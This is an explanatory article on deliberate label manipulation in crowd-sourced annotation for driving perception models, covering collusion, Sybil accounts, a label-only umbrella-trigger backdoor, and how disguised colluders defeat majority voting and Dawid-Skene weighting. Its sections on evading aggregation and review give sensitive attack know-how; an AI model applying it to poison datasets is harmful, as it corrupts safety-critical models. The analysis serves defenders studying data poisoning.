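# Malicious Annotators and Label Manipulation in Crowd-Sourced Labeling

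## How does a crowd-labeling pipeline work, and where can an annotator tamper with it?

Crowd-sourced labeling spreads the work of describing data over many people, most of whom the buyer of the labels never meets. Cars and robots use perception models, which are trained on such labels, to recognize what their sensors record. People mark the pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in many images, and training adjusts the model to match these marks. An annotator (or worker) is a person, or an account posing as one, who supplies labels for pay or as a volunteer. Label manipulation means deliberately supplying false labels. It is a form of data poisoning, an attack that corrupts a model through its training data.

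People in the industry worry mostly about accidental causes of wrong labels. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from automotive companies and research institutes. It lists 18 recurring kinds of annotation error, including wrong classes, badly drawn boxes and vague instructions, but none is deliberate falsification. The ordinary safeguards of a labeling pipeline are aimed at mistakes, and their success at catching those doesn't show how well they work against deliberate falsification.

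### What a perception label contains

A frame from a test car's front camera might show a van at the curb, a cyclist, and a pedestrian holding an umbrella. The simplest label is one class for the whole picture, such as "city street", but a model that has to find objects needs one entry per object. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) writes each entry as five values: a class and the coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box. The pedestrian's entry might be (person, 400, 300, 480, 540), with coordinates in pixels. An annotator can falsify the entry by changing the class, moving a corner or deleting the entry. Deleting it trains the model to treat that part of the picture as background.

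An outline follows the object's edge more closely, either as a polygon or as a mask that gives each pixel a class. Data from cars with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, also needs labels in three dimensions. Scale AI's *Create Sensor Fusion Tasks*, documentation from a large labeling vendor, lists 3D boxes (cuboids), classes for the points of a laser scan, 3D keypoints and polygons seen from above. In video, a track links the cyclist's boxes by giving them the same identity number in every frame. If an annotator swaps the cyclist's number with the van's halfway through a clip, the cyclist's recorded path follows the van from then on, even though every box is correct.

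The usual measure of how much two people's boxes overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1. Suppose a second annotator draws the pedestrian's box at the same size but 20 pixels further right. The two boxes share 14,400 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

### From upload to training set

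An engineer at the customer uploads the frame with thousands of others and writes instructions. A model then drafts the labels. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a data pipeline for driving models, the draft covers objects, lanes, stop lines, signal states and tracks, and people then review it. An annotator doesn't normally influence the draft but can exploit its errors. Someone who wants cyclists to go unlabeled can wait for frames in which the model missed one and press "accept". To an outside observer, this looks the same as trusting automatic drafts too much, a problem that one of the experts described to Saeeda and colleagues.

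The next step is assignment, which determines which images a dishonest annotator sees. CVAT's *Complete workflow guide for organizations*, the manual for a common annotation tool, describes a workflow in which a manager enters an annotator's name on each job. On an open marketplace, workers choose from the available tasks.

Several people may then label the same frame. Redundancy, written r, is the number of annotators who independently label the same item. With r = 3, three people each draw a box around the pedestrian without seeing the others' boxes. AWS's *Annotation consolidation*, from the manual for Amazon's labeling service SageMaker Ground Truth, gives defaults of three workers for image classification, three for masks and five for boxes. CVAT's *Consensus-based annotation* recommends repeated labeling because it filters out noise, outliers and one person's bias. This reasoning assumes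 that annotators work independently. If two of three have agreed beforehand to call the cyclist a pedestrian, the honest label becomes the outlier and may be filtered out.

The requester can test annotators by mixing in gold questions, which are items whose correct label the requester already knows. For example, an expert draws a box around the van in one frame, and the platform inserts that frame into an annotator's job and compares the annotator's box with the expert's. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots* calls such frames honeypots and says that 5–15% of the data is typically enough to estimate quality. CVAT can mix honeypots only into unordered images, so the method doesn't work for video and tracks, which make up much of driving data. For those, CVAT compares the annotator's ordinary work with an expert's labels on a subset of the same frames.

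The platform now combines the answers into a consensus label, the single label it keeps for the item. If two annotators choose "cyclist" and one "pedestrian", majority voting keeps "cyclist". Other rules apply to other kinds of label:

- For classes, AWS uses a worker-quality model, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and the true labels together and weights the answers accordingly. An annotator with an estimated reliability of 95% then counts for more than one with 60%.
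- For boxes, the service looks for the most similar ones by IoU and averages them. A skewed box that still passes as similar therefore pulls the average toward itself.
- For masks, each pixel gets its own vote, and a smoothing step takes the neighboring pixels into account.

A senior annotator reviews the outcome of the vote. In CVAT, the reviewer can move, resize or delete a merged box, or change its attributes. Because this review comes after the vote, one reviewer can overrule any number of annotators. Finally, the customer checks the delivery, accepts it and exports the labels into the training set. A label audit, which searches a finished dataset for wrong labels, can still find them before or after training. For instance, an engineer might list every frame in which a trained model detects a cyclist but the labels include none.

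### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Having three or five strangers vote on every image is a practice from open micro-task markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a requester posts small tasks to a large pool of registered workers. Automotive labeling has partly moved away from this design. AWS's *Workforces* includes vendor-managed and private teams alongside the Mechanical Turk crowd. AWS no longer admits new customers to Ground Truth. Experts told Saeeda and colleagues that a carmaker sets the requirements and suppliers pass them down the supply chain to the annotators, and that the requirements sometimes arrive incomplete or altered.

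In *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation*, Kothari, Thoppanahalli Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), all at the labeling vendor Centific, describe the typical modern pipeline as one in which a model drafts labels, one person corrects them and another reviews the result. They compare two ways to staff it. Using one annotator and one reviewer is cheap but provides no second opinion for comparison. Using two annotators and a reviewer who reconciles their labels makes it possible to measure agreement, at about twice the annotation cost. Voxel51's *Annotation Workflows* has a ready-made template for the simpler arrangement, with one annotation stage and one review stage, and another template that adds a second review for high-stakes labels.

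Recent driving datasets fit the pattern. For the written explanations of driving decisions in *nuReasoning* (2026), one expert reviewed the model's drafts and a second audited the result. For those in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a different annotator checked each labeled instance. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes the KITScenes dataset, for which models drafted the traffic signs and people verified them, but annotators labeled map lanes by hand because automatic methods were not yet reliable. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that drafts cut manual work on masks by up to 33–36%.

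Projects still collect repeated human judgments when a small set has to be very good. CVAT suggests this mainly for gold data, since labeling 3% of the images three to five times costs only about 10–15% of what labeling the full dataset once would. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) required all three evaluators to agree on each description in its evaluation set. This pattern comes from individual projects and manuals, so it doesn't measure how common these practices are across the industry.

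For a saboteur the change matters a good deal. Kothari and colleagues model the errors that remain at the end as a product:

final error rate = e₀ × (1 − d_ann) × (1 − d_rev)

Here e₀ is the share of wrong drafts, d_ann is the share of those errors that the annotator catches, and d_rev is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. With 15% wrong drafts and illustrative catch rates of 80% for the annotator and 50% for the reviewer, 1.5% of the labels end up wrong. The formula applies only when the annotator is trying to label correctly. When the annotator plants the error, the first two factors drop out and the false label survives with probability 1 − d_rev. In a pipeline with one annotator and one reviewer, the only other defenses are gold questions and later audits.

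Reviewers don't check every label. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the same interview project, reports that manual checks were cut from 10% to 5% because of deadline and cost pressure. If there are 20 false labels, a random 5% sample has about a 36% chance of missing all of them, compared with about 12% for a 10% sample.

Vendors fill part of the gap with software. In Scale AI's own account, *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*, AI agents check each annotation against the project's rules and people handle the edge cases. An example in V7's *Use workflows to manage your projects* uses a model as the second voter and sends an image on to review if the person's mask and the model's overlap by 90%. A model won't collude with annotators, but an annotator who has learned where it makes mistakes can deliberately submit the same wrong labels.

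### Who supplies false labels

Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, sort annotators on yes/no questions by error rate. Good annotators err less than 35% of the time, random ones between 35% and 65%, and bad ones more than 65%. Random annotators add only noise. But annotators who work out the right answer and always give the opposite provide as much information as an honest expert once the inversion is detected, despite their low accuracy.

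One method scores each annotator on items that experts have labeled. The score is (p − q)(1 − E), where p is the share of right answers, q is the share of wrong ones, and E is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when p is one half. An annotator who gets 95% right scores about 0.64, one who guesses at random and gets 50% right scores 0, and one who gets 5% right scores about −0.64. The method gives a high weight to annotators at both extremes and reverses the answers of those at the negative extreme.

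That trick needs a yes/no question and a liar who lies nearly all the time. With ten classes, knowing that "van" is a lie still leaves nine possible labels. Motive can't be inferred from the score either. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi call people who have misread the instructions "unintentionally malicious" because their answers look the same as those of deliberate liars. A serious attacker will also avoid constant lying. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) simulates attackers who answer some tasks correctly to pass for honest workers. It therefore helps to classify bad annotators by motive and position as well as by accuracy.

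| Who | Motive | Typical trace | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless worker | None; haste or fatigue | Scattered errors, more of them on hard items | Misses the cyclist behind the van |
| Spammer | Pay for no effort | Answers unrelated to the image | Clicks "car" on everything |
| Colluder | Shared with partners | The same false label from several accounts | Three accounts all call the cyclist a pedestrian |
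| Saboteur | Wants the model to fail | Mostly correct work, false on items that matter | Deletes pedestrians with umbrellas |
| Dishonest reviewer | Any of these | Correct labels changed after the vote | "Corrects" cyclists to pedestrians |
| Dishonest vendor | Cost or sabotage | Can affect a whole delivery | Sells three opinions and copies one annotator's box three times |

The categories overlap. Colluders are annotators or accounts that agree on which false labels to give. They may be saboteurs, or they may just be copying to save effort. One person can also act as several colluders by using Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts controlled by one person or group. For example, one annotator could register five times and cast all five votes on the same box. Tahmasebian and colleagues treat creating such accounts as the way an attacker gains access, and choosing the false answers as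 a separate, later problem.

Research on voting mostly treats the crowd as equals and discusses reviewers and vendors less often. Reviewers need the power to overrule annotators, and honest ones use it. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues about supervisors who change an annotation because they interpret the scene differently. If changes are recorded at all, a dishonest one would look much the same in the record. Inadequate review and poor logging are among the 18 error types in the companion study.

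### Aims, knowledge and freedom

An attacker's crudest aim is to make as many consensus labels wrong as possible. Tahmasebian and colleagues call this an untargeted attack, as opposed to a targeted attack on a chosen subset of tasks. In perception data, a targeted attack usually means a targeted label flip, which puts false labels on chosen items to make the model fail in a chosen way. For example, an attacker might relabel cyclists as pedestrians and change nothing else, trying to produce a model that misjudges cyclists but otherwise performs normally.

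A backdoor is a still narrower fault in a trained model, one that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Zhao and colleagues used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. They searched the labels for a person and an umbrella whose boxes were positioned to match this pattern, then either deleted the person's label or changed it to "stop sign". They altered only labels and left the images untouched, because a customer who outsources only the annotation keeps the original images and can check them for edits. In their experiment, they altered the labels of 1,779 of the 118,287 training images, or 1.5%.

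Tahmasebian and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. A black-box attacker knows only the assigned tasks, a white-box attacker knows everyone else's answers and the combining rule, and a gray-box attacker knows part of this. The black-box attacker has to rely on rules of thumb, such as lying on some tasks and telling the truth on others. The white-box attacker can compute the set of answers that flips the most consensus labels while keeping the false accounts' estimated reliability high. For example, if two honest annotators disagree about the cyclist, a third vote decides the label and barely lowers the attacker's estimated reliability. The combining rule is easier to learn than other people's answers, since CVAT and AWS describe theirs in public manuals, but reviewers and vendors may see those answers as part of their job.

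Freedom to choose which items to label may matter more than either of the other two. The attacker in *CIS-BA* searches the complete training set for people under umbrellas and finds 1,779 images. A vendor could do that, but an annotator who receives 1% of the images at random, with one annotator per image, would see only about 18 of them. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack works only if it reaches more than 0.9% of the training images, here about 1,065, so a lone annotator using this trigger would have to label roughly 60% of the dataset.

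### Three ways to count an attack

Claims about how many bad annotators a pipeline can tolerate often mix up two quantities, the worker share and the label share. The worker share is the fraction of annotators the attacker controls. The label share is the fraction of all submitted labels that come from those annotators, including any correct labels. The two are equal if every annotator submits the same number of labels, which rarely happens in practice. One real dataset that Tahmasebian and colleagues use has 176 workers, three answers per task and an average of about 141 answers per worker. For their simulated crowds, they draw assignments from a power law, so a few workers do a large part of the work.

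If 10 of 100 annotators are dishonest, the worker share is 10%. If each honest annotator submits 100 labels and each dishonest one submits 300, the label share is 3,000 out of 12,000, or 25%. With three labels per item (r = 3), there are 4,000 items. Even if honest annotators never err, the share of corrupted consensus labels depends on which items the attackers label. If items are assigned randomly and the attackers all give the same false answer on any item they share, they form a majority on about 16% of items. If they can choose their items and put exactly two false labels on each, they corrupt 1,500 items, or 37.5%.

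Attackers may also aim to corrupt far fewer labels. Ten annotators who pair up to lie on 40 items and work honestly on the rest still make up 10% of the workers and supply 25% of the labels, but they corrupt only 1% of the consensus labels. If those 40 items show cyclists at night, and the dataset has 50 such items, four-fifths of them now have the wrong consensus label.

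## How many colluding annotators does it take to outvote the honest ones?

If three annotators vote on each item, two colluders assigned to the same item decide its label. With five annotators, it takes three colluders. These numbers are the same whether the workforce has ten people or ten thousand, but how often enough colluders end up on the same item varies, depending mostly on who assigns the work.

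### Random assignment

In the best case for the requester, the platform picks the annotators for each item at random, colluders always give the same false label, and honest annotators never make mistakes. The colluders' label share, q, is the chance that a given vote comes from a colluder.

With three votes, colluders can win in two ways. Two of the three annotators may be colluders, which has probability q²(1 − q) for each of the three places the honest annotator could take. Or all three may be colluders, with probability q³. Together:

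P(three votes) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

With five votes, colluders need three, four or all five. There are ten ways to choose which three votes are theirs and five ways to choose which four:

P(five votes) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Colluders' share of votes (q) | Items they win with three votes | Items they win with five votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
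| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are plain arithmetic from the two formulas, as are the worked examples below. Nobody measured them in a real workforce.

Solving the formulas for q shows that, to corrupt 1% of the items, colluders need about 5.9% of the votes when each item gets three votes and 10.6% when each gets five. In a workforce of 1,000 people who all do the same amount of work, that means 59 colluders in the first case and 106 in the second.

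Adding votes works well against a small group of colluders but poorly against a large one. If colluders cast 20% of the votes, keeping the corrupted share below 1% takes thirteen votes per item. Researchers faced the same problem in volunteer computing, where strangers' home computers each do a piece of a large calculation. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta puts the error rate of voting at roughly (cf)^m, where f is the fraction of saboteurs, m is the number of matching results the project waits for, and c lies between 1.7 and 4. Waiting for two matching results is the same as taking a majority of three, and with c = 1.73 the expression becomes 3f², the main term of the three-vote formula. Extrapolating from simulations with 200 workers, Sarmenta found that reaching an error rate of one in a million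 with 20% saboteurs would take more than 32 times the original work.

Few label buyers need an error rate as low as one in a million, but even projects that care about sabotage limit redundancy because of the extra work. *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* (Domingues, Sousa and Silva, 2007) reports that the volunteer project Einstein@home cut its copies of each task from three to two when the tasks needed more computation.

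The formulas assume a large pool of annotators. In a vendor team of ten with two colluders, the colluders hold a majority on 6.7% of three-vote items, compared with 10.4% in a large pool with the same share of colluders, because once one colluder is assigned to an item, only one of the nine remaining annotators is a colluder. If the same three people label every frame of a clip, the average share of corrupted items stays the same, but those items are concentrated in particular clips. Colluders with 10% of the votes then control 2.8% of whole clips, and in a set of 50 clips there is about a 76% chance that they control at least one.

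Random assignment also makes most of the colluders' false labels fail. At q = 10%, a colluder's false label wins only if at least one of the other two annotators is also a colluder, which happens 19% of the time. In the other 81% of cases, two honest annotators contradict the colluder, and a worker-quality model can use the record of that disagreement.

### Honest mistakes count as votes for the colluders

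Honest annotators sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each item has two possible labels, cyclist or pedestrian, and honest annotators pick the wrong one 10% of the time. Three honest annotators then produce a wrong consensus label on 2.8% of items. If a colluder who always gives the wrong answer replaces one of them, the consensus is wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which happens on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of items. One colluder acting alone therefore raises the error rate on the items they label almost sevenfold.

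If honest annotators also make mistakes, at rate e, each vote is wrong with probability p = q + (1 − q)e, and p replaces q in the formulas above. With 10% colluders and 10% honest error, p is 19%, and three votes give the wrong label on 9.5% of items. Either problem alone would give the wrong label on 2.8%.

This helps to explain the result of an experiment by Tahmasebian and colleagues. They added attackers who always answered wrongly to a real yes/no dataset with three answers per item. The accuracy of majority voting fell almost in a straight line, not slowly at first as the table above would suggest. The honest workers in that dataset were right only 79% of the time on average, so their mistakes often supplied the second wrong vote that an attacker needed. With honest workers of that accuracy, the formula gives a similar decline, from 89% with no attackers to 80% with 10%, 69% with 20%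 and 58% with 30%. Majority voting withstood the attackers better in a dataset with twenty answers per item.

The items on which honest people disagree are therefore the easiest to manipulate. If honest annotators err 30% of the time on some kind of image, one colluder among three annotators can make the majority vote wrong on 51% of such images. If honest annotators err only 2% of the time, that falls to 4%. Adding two more honest annotators lowers the 51% only to 35%.

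Some images are so hard to label that a single dishonest vote could decide the result. For ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs, Deng (2009) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a picture showed a given category of thing. When two workers said yes, they were right 97% of the time for "cat" but only 83% of the time for "Burmese cat". One of the example pictures split six users three to three. In driving data, a person pushing a bicycle or a distant figure at dusk probably divides annotators in a similar way.

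With more than two classes, an attacker has to choose the false label more carefully. Suppose honest annotators still err 10% of the time but spread their mistakes evenly over nine wrong classes. The chance that at least one of two honest annotators picks the colluder's class is then only about 2%. In another 17% of cases all three answers differ, and the outcome depends on how the platform breaks ties. A lone colluder is more likely to succeed by copying a common mistake. For example, honest annotators are much more likely to mislabel a cyclist as a pedestrian than as a traffic light.

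Outvoting the honest annotators is even easier for attackers who know the other answers. In simulations by Tahmasebian and colleagues, these white-box attackers needed to be a much smaller percentage of the annotators to bring accuracy down to zero than attackers who always lied.

### When annotators choose their own items

Everything in the table depends on random assignment. On an open marketplace, two accounts can pick the same item, take two of its three places, and control its label, however many honest people work elsewhere on the project. Domingues and colleagues make the same point about volunteer computing, where saboteurs who control a majority of a task's copies get around replication.

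More votes per item give little protection against colluders who waste no votes. They put exactly two false labels on each three-vote item and three on each five-vote item. If each item gets r votes and colluders supply a share s of all labels, they can win a fraction 2rs/(r + 1) of the items. With 10% of the labels, they can win 15% of items at r = 3 and 16.7% at r = 5. Under random assignment, the same 10% would win 2.8% and 0.86%. Raising r from three to five does force the attacker to recruit a third account and do 50% more work per corrupted item, which may matter if accounts are hard to get.

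Colluders gain a lot from even partial control over which items they label. Suppose they can't pick their partners' items but can skip images they don't want. They supply 2% of all labels and put them all on images with cyclists, which make up 5% of the dataset. They then cast 40% of the votes on those images and, with three votes per image, win about 35% of them. If they had spread the same labels over the whole dataset, they would have won 0.12% of items. A figure for the whole workforce doesn't show this concentration, so a requester who worries about one class would need to calculate q for that class.

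The attackers have to find the items before honest workers take two of the three places, and they have to pass as separate people on the platform. A requester can remove most of their advantage by assigning items randomly and limiting skips.

### Votes bought only on disagreement

Requesters often save money by buying two votes, and a third only if those two differ. *Review Policy Use Cases*, in Amazon's Mechanical Turk manual, applies this rule to a task in which workers categorize products. Amazon set Mechanical Turk's closing date for September 30, 2026, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, but the rule is easy to rebuild on any other platform.

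If voting stops once two annotators agree, two colluders who vote first decide the label. Under random assignment, early stopping corrupts no more items than always buying three votes, since two matching votes decide the result either way, but it leaves less evidence. At q = 10%, colluders win 2.8% of items under either scheme. If the requester always buys three votes, an honest annotator has objected on all but about 4% of those items. With early stopping, about 36% of them look unanimous because the vote ended before any honest annotator saw the image. A reviewer who checks only disputed items would miss all of these.

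The comparison looks worse for a requester who would otherwise have bought five votes on every item, because stopping at two matching votes raises the corrupted share from 0.86% to 2.8%. Where annotators choose their own items, colluders can decide an item's label just by voting on it first.

ImageNet used a more careful version, in which the number of votes varied by category. Deng had at least ten people vote on a sample of images in each category and used their answers to estimate how much a given set of votes could be trusted. Votes on the remaining images were then collected until the estimate passed a threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat", because they would only bring the estimate to 0.90. Ambiguous categories get more votes, which is the right response to honest confusion. But the estimates are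 based on how workers behaved on the sample, so two accounts that answered honestly there could later push any picture they liked into the "cat" category, which requires the fewest votes.

### Experiments that add colluders

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, cite three earlier papers on workers who collude to steer a majority vote. The oldest is *Mechanical Cheat* by Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2012), on cheating schemes on crowdsourcing platforms. Ueda and colleagues used four datasets of answers to questions about text. In two of them they noticed likely spammers, who answered many yes/no questions at about chance level, but the colluders in their experiments are artificial.

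These colluders answered every item, and all gave the same randomly drawn label. The experimenters kept adding them until malicious accounts supplied half of all labels. Accuracy fell significantly on all four datasets, both under majority voting and under two worker-quality models that had coped well with spammers who answered at random. A colluder's vote does more harm than a spammer's because it always matches the other colluders' votes.

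A few accounts can supply as many labels as all the honest workers combined. In one of the datasets, which has 164 workers and ten labels per item, ten accounts that label every item would do this while making up less than 6% of the enlarged workforce. These colluders gave randomly drawn labels, which are right half the time when a question has two possible answers, so colluders who deliberately chose the wrong answer would do more damage.

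Ueda and colleagues got better results by giving less weight to people who answer a large share of the items. I expect that benefit to shrink in practice, because the artificial colluders were designed to be the busiest workers, and a group that answers only the items it wants to corrupt wouldn't stand out this way. Weighted voting can also do worse than plain majority voting, as it did in a simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) once about 30% of the workers were saboteurs.

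### The limit at half

No way of counting votes helps once most of the votes on an item are coordinated lies. If 60 honest annotators call a figure a cyclist and 40 colluders call it a pedestrian, the vote is 60 to 40 for cyclist. The vote is the same if, on a different picture, 40 honest annotators say pedestrian and 60 colluders say cyclist, but the true answer is now pedestrian. A rule that uses only the votes must return the same label in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Majority voting is right in the first case only because honest annotators outnumber colluders there.

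This limit applies to each item separately. Colluders who supply 2% of all labels can still be two of the three voters on a frame they have chosen. The labels for that frame would then be pedestrian, pedestrian, cyclist, the same as if two honest annotators had voted correctly and a third had made a mistake.

Comparing answers across many items can help expose careless colluders, because honest annotators mostly make their mistakes independently, while accounts that always give identical answers leave a pattern. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tries to identify dishonest annotators from the answers alone, but its method assumes that the honest annotators err independently, do better than random guessing and number more than K², where K is the number of classes. A yes/no question would therefore need at least 5 honest annotators, and a question with ten classes at least 101.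 The method also assumes that the adversaries haven't seen the honest answers. Colluders who imitate ordinary mistakes and occasionally disagree with each other on purpose would remove much of the pattern.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) deals with crowds in which most workers are adversaries by sending a few selected items to a trusted oracle, a source of correct labels such as an expert. The method relies on a bound on the share of votes a wrong answer can get. If a fraction α of the crowd is honest and errs at rate η, that share is at most 1 − (1 − η)α, which is 64% when 40% of workers are honest and err 10% of the time. An answer with more support than this must be right. If the majority is smaller, the item is worth sending to the expert, because a single expert label exposes everyone who gave the false answer. Colluders can avoid exposure only by answering correctly.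 However, the bound applies to the crowd as a whole, and a typical item gets only three votes. All three may come from colluders, so even a unanimous answer can be false.

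## Do worker-quality models stop colluders?

Worker-quality models work well against colluders who lie on every item, but they can do worse than a plain majority vote against colluders who answer most items correctly and lie on a few. Both results occur because the models have no correct labels and instead score each annotator by how well that person's answers fit everyone else's.

### How the Dawid-Skene model weighs annotators

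Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard worker-quality model in 1979. It gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each answer for each true class. One annotator's table might show that she labels 90% of cyclists correctly and calls the other 10% pedestrians, and that she labels 95% of pedestrians correctly and calls the other 5% cyclists.

At the start, nobody knows these percentages or the true labels. Anyone who had the labels could work out the percentages by counting, and anyone who had the percentages could work out the most likely labels. The model alternates between the two, using a procedure called expectation-maximization. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, spell out its steps for questions with two possible answers:

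- The expectation step holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes the probability that each image shows a cyclist. It starts from the share of cyclists in the dataset, and every answer then changes the odds. If the annotator above says "cyclist", the odds of a cyclist go up by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. If she says "pedestrian", they go down by a factor of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5.
- The maximization step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the matrices. To find how often she recognizes cyclists, it adds up the cyclist probabilities of the images she called "cyclist" and divides by the total for all the images she labeled. An image that is 70% likely to show a cyclist counts as 0.7 of a cyclist.

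The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The consensus label is then "cyclist" wherever the probability is above one half.

Suppose four honest annotators, A to D, and one liar all label the same 20 images. Each honest annotator makes two mistakes. A and B both get image 1 wrong, and the other six mistakes fall on six different images. The liar gets all 20 wrong. Majority voting labels 19 images correctly but gets image 1 wrong, because A, B and the liar outvote C and D. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses a single accuracy figure for each annotator, treats the two classes as equally common and starts from the majority vote.

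| Annotator | First estimate (agreement with the majority vote) | Final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 95% | 90% |
| C and D | 85% | 90% |
| Liar | 5% | 0% |

With the first estimates, A and B together still outweigh C and D on image 1, by 361 to 32. But the liar is estimated to be right only 5% of the time, so their vote for the wrong label counts as 19 to 1 evidence for the correct one. This gives the correct label a probability of 63%. One more round raises that to 96%, and the estimates then settle at the annotators' true accuracies. The liar's vote improved the result, because image 1 would have been a two-two tie without it.

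This is a weighted vote. On a question with two answers, the vote of an annotator with estimated accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy, 1.39 at 80%, 0 at 50% and −2.94 at 5%. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that majority voting, weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene model are all weighted sums that differ only in how they set the weights.

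ZenCrowd simplifies the model by giving each annotator a single probability of being right. GLAD builds on this idea by also estimating how difficult each item is. The choice of model matters more when there are many classes. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), a full confusion matrix for L classes has L(L − 1) free parameters per annotator, which often leads to overfitting on small datasets. With ten classes, there are 90 parameters, so an annotator who has labeled 142 items has supplied fewer than two labels per parameter.

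The single-number models also get less information from liars when there are ten classes. An annotator with 5% accuracy has a weight of only −0.75 if their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine classes. A model with a full confusion matrix can get more if the annotator lies consistently, for instance by always swapping cyclists and pedestrians.

### Colluders who always lie

Miao and colleagues tested the Dawid-Skene model on a dataset of 2,134 photographs of faces. The dataset held 17,729 labels from 64 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, about eight per photograph, for whether the smile was a Duchenne smile (a smile of real enjoyment). The researchers added artificial accounts that always contradicted the honest workers' consensus. Even when these accounts made up 27% of the workers, they changed few of the model's labels, because the model assigned them very low reliability.

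*Confident in the Crowd* simulated 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, although their results varied more between runs as saboteurs were added. Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight rules for combining answers and found that Dawid-Skene was one of the two most resistant to accounts that always lied.

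In that comparison, the accuracy of the probabilistic models fell to zero once liars made up 40% to 50% of the workers. Accuracy fell below chance because every solution on a two-answer question has a mirror image that explains the answers equally well, with all the labels swapped and the honest and lying annotators switched. When most answers are lies, the procedure settles on the mirror image and treats the honest annotators as the liars.

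*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) reports methods that detected and used adversarial answers. It leaves for future work the case where a group submits the same wrong answer, and warns that a large enough group might severely affect any method that works without known correct labels.

### Why honest work buys influence

Most of this research assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another and that each annotator is equally likely to make a mistake on every item, as Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*. The full Dawid-Skene model lets an annotator's error rate differ between true classes, but not between two images of the same class. Colluders can break both assumptions by telling the truth where a lie would fail and lying together where it could succeed.

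Suppose a colluder labels 200 images. On 180 of them the honest annotators agree, and the colluder gives the same correct answer. On the other 20 the honest annotators are divided, and the colluder supports the false label. The colluder's answers match the consensus 90% of the time even if the model rejects every false label, and 100% of the time if it accepts them all as correct. When the model accepts a false label, it raises its estimate of the colluder's reliability and lowers its estimate for the honest annotators who were right about that image, so it is more likely to accept later false labels.

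Weighted voting can let one colluder outvote two honest annotators. Suppose two honest annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, label a figure "cyclist", and a colluder with an estimated accuracy of 95% labels it "pedestrian". The honest votes have a combined weight of 2.77 and the colluder's vote has a weight of 2.94, so the consensus label becomes "pedestrian". Plain majority voting would have chosen "cyclist" by two votes to one.

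A second colluder makes the problem worse because the model treats two matching votes as separate observations. Two colluders rated 95% accurate have a combined weight of 5.89, more than the 5.55 of four honest annotators rated 80% accurate. The colluders' agreement is not evidence about the image, since they arranged it beforehand. This helps explain why the colluders in the experiment by Ueda and colleagues defeated worker-quality models that had coped with random spammers.

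A confusion matrix catches some selective lies that a single reliability figure would miss. If 50 of a colluder's 1,000 images show cyclists and the colluder labels all 50 as pedestrians, overall accuracy is still 95%. But the matrix would show 0% accuracy on cyclists, and the model would discount the colluder's answers on that class. To get around this, the colluder could lie only about the ten cyclists photographed at night. The matrix would then show 80% accuracy on cyclists, which looks like an ordinary annotator having trouble with a hard class. Dawid-Skene has no separate entry for night-time cyclists unless the requester makes them a separate class.

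### Two colluders among 64 workers

Miao and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness. Their attacker controls a few accounts and tries to change as many consensus labels as possible while also giving those accounts high estimated reliability. The accounts receive randomly chosen items, so the attacker can decide only how they answer.

On the smile dataset, two colluders with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the consensus labels, or more than 213 photographs. They supplied 500 of the 18,229 labels (2.7%) and didn't stand out by volume, since an average honest worker had labeled 277 photographs. Two random sets of 250 photographs would cover about 470 different ones, so the number of changed photographs was nearly half the number the colluders labeled. Some of the changes may have been to photographs that neither colluder labeled, because their answers also affect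 how much weight honest workers get.

When disguised colluders made up 27% of the workers, they changed nearly half of the final labels. They submitted 27% of the labels in this test, because each colluder labeled as many items as the average honest worker. Accounts that always lied had little effect when they made up the same share of workers. In a separate test with 5% colluders, the model rated the disguised accounts as highly reliable compared with the honest workers.

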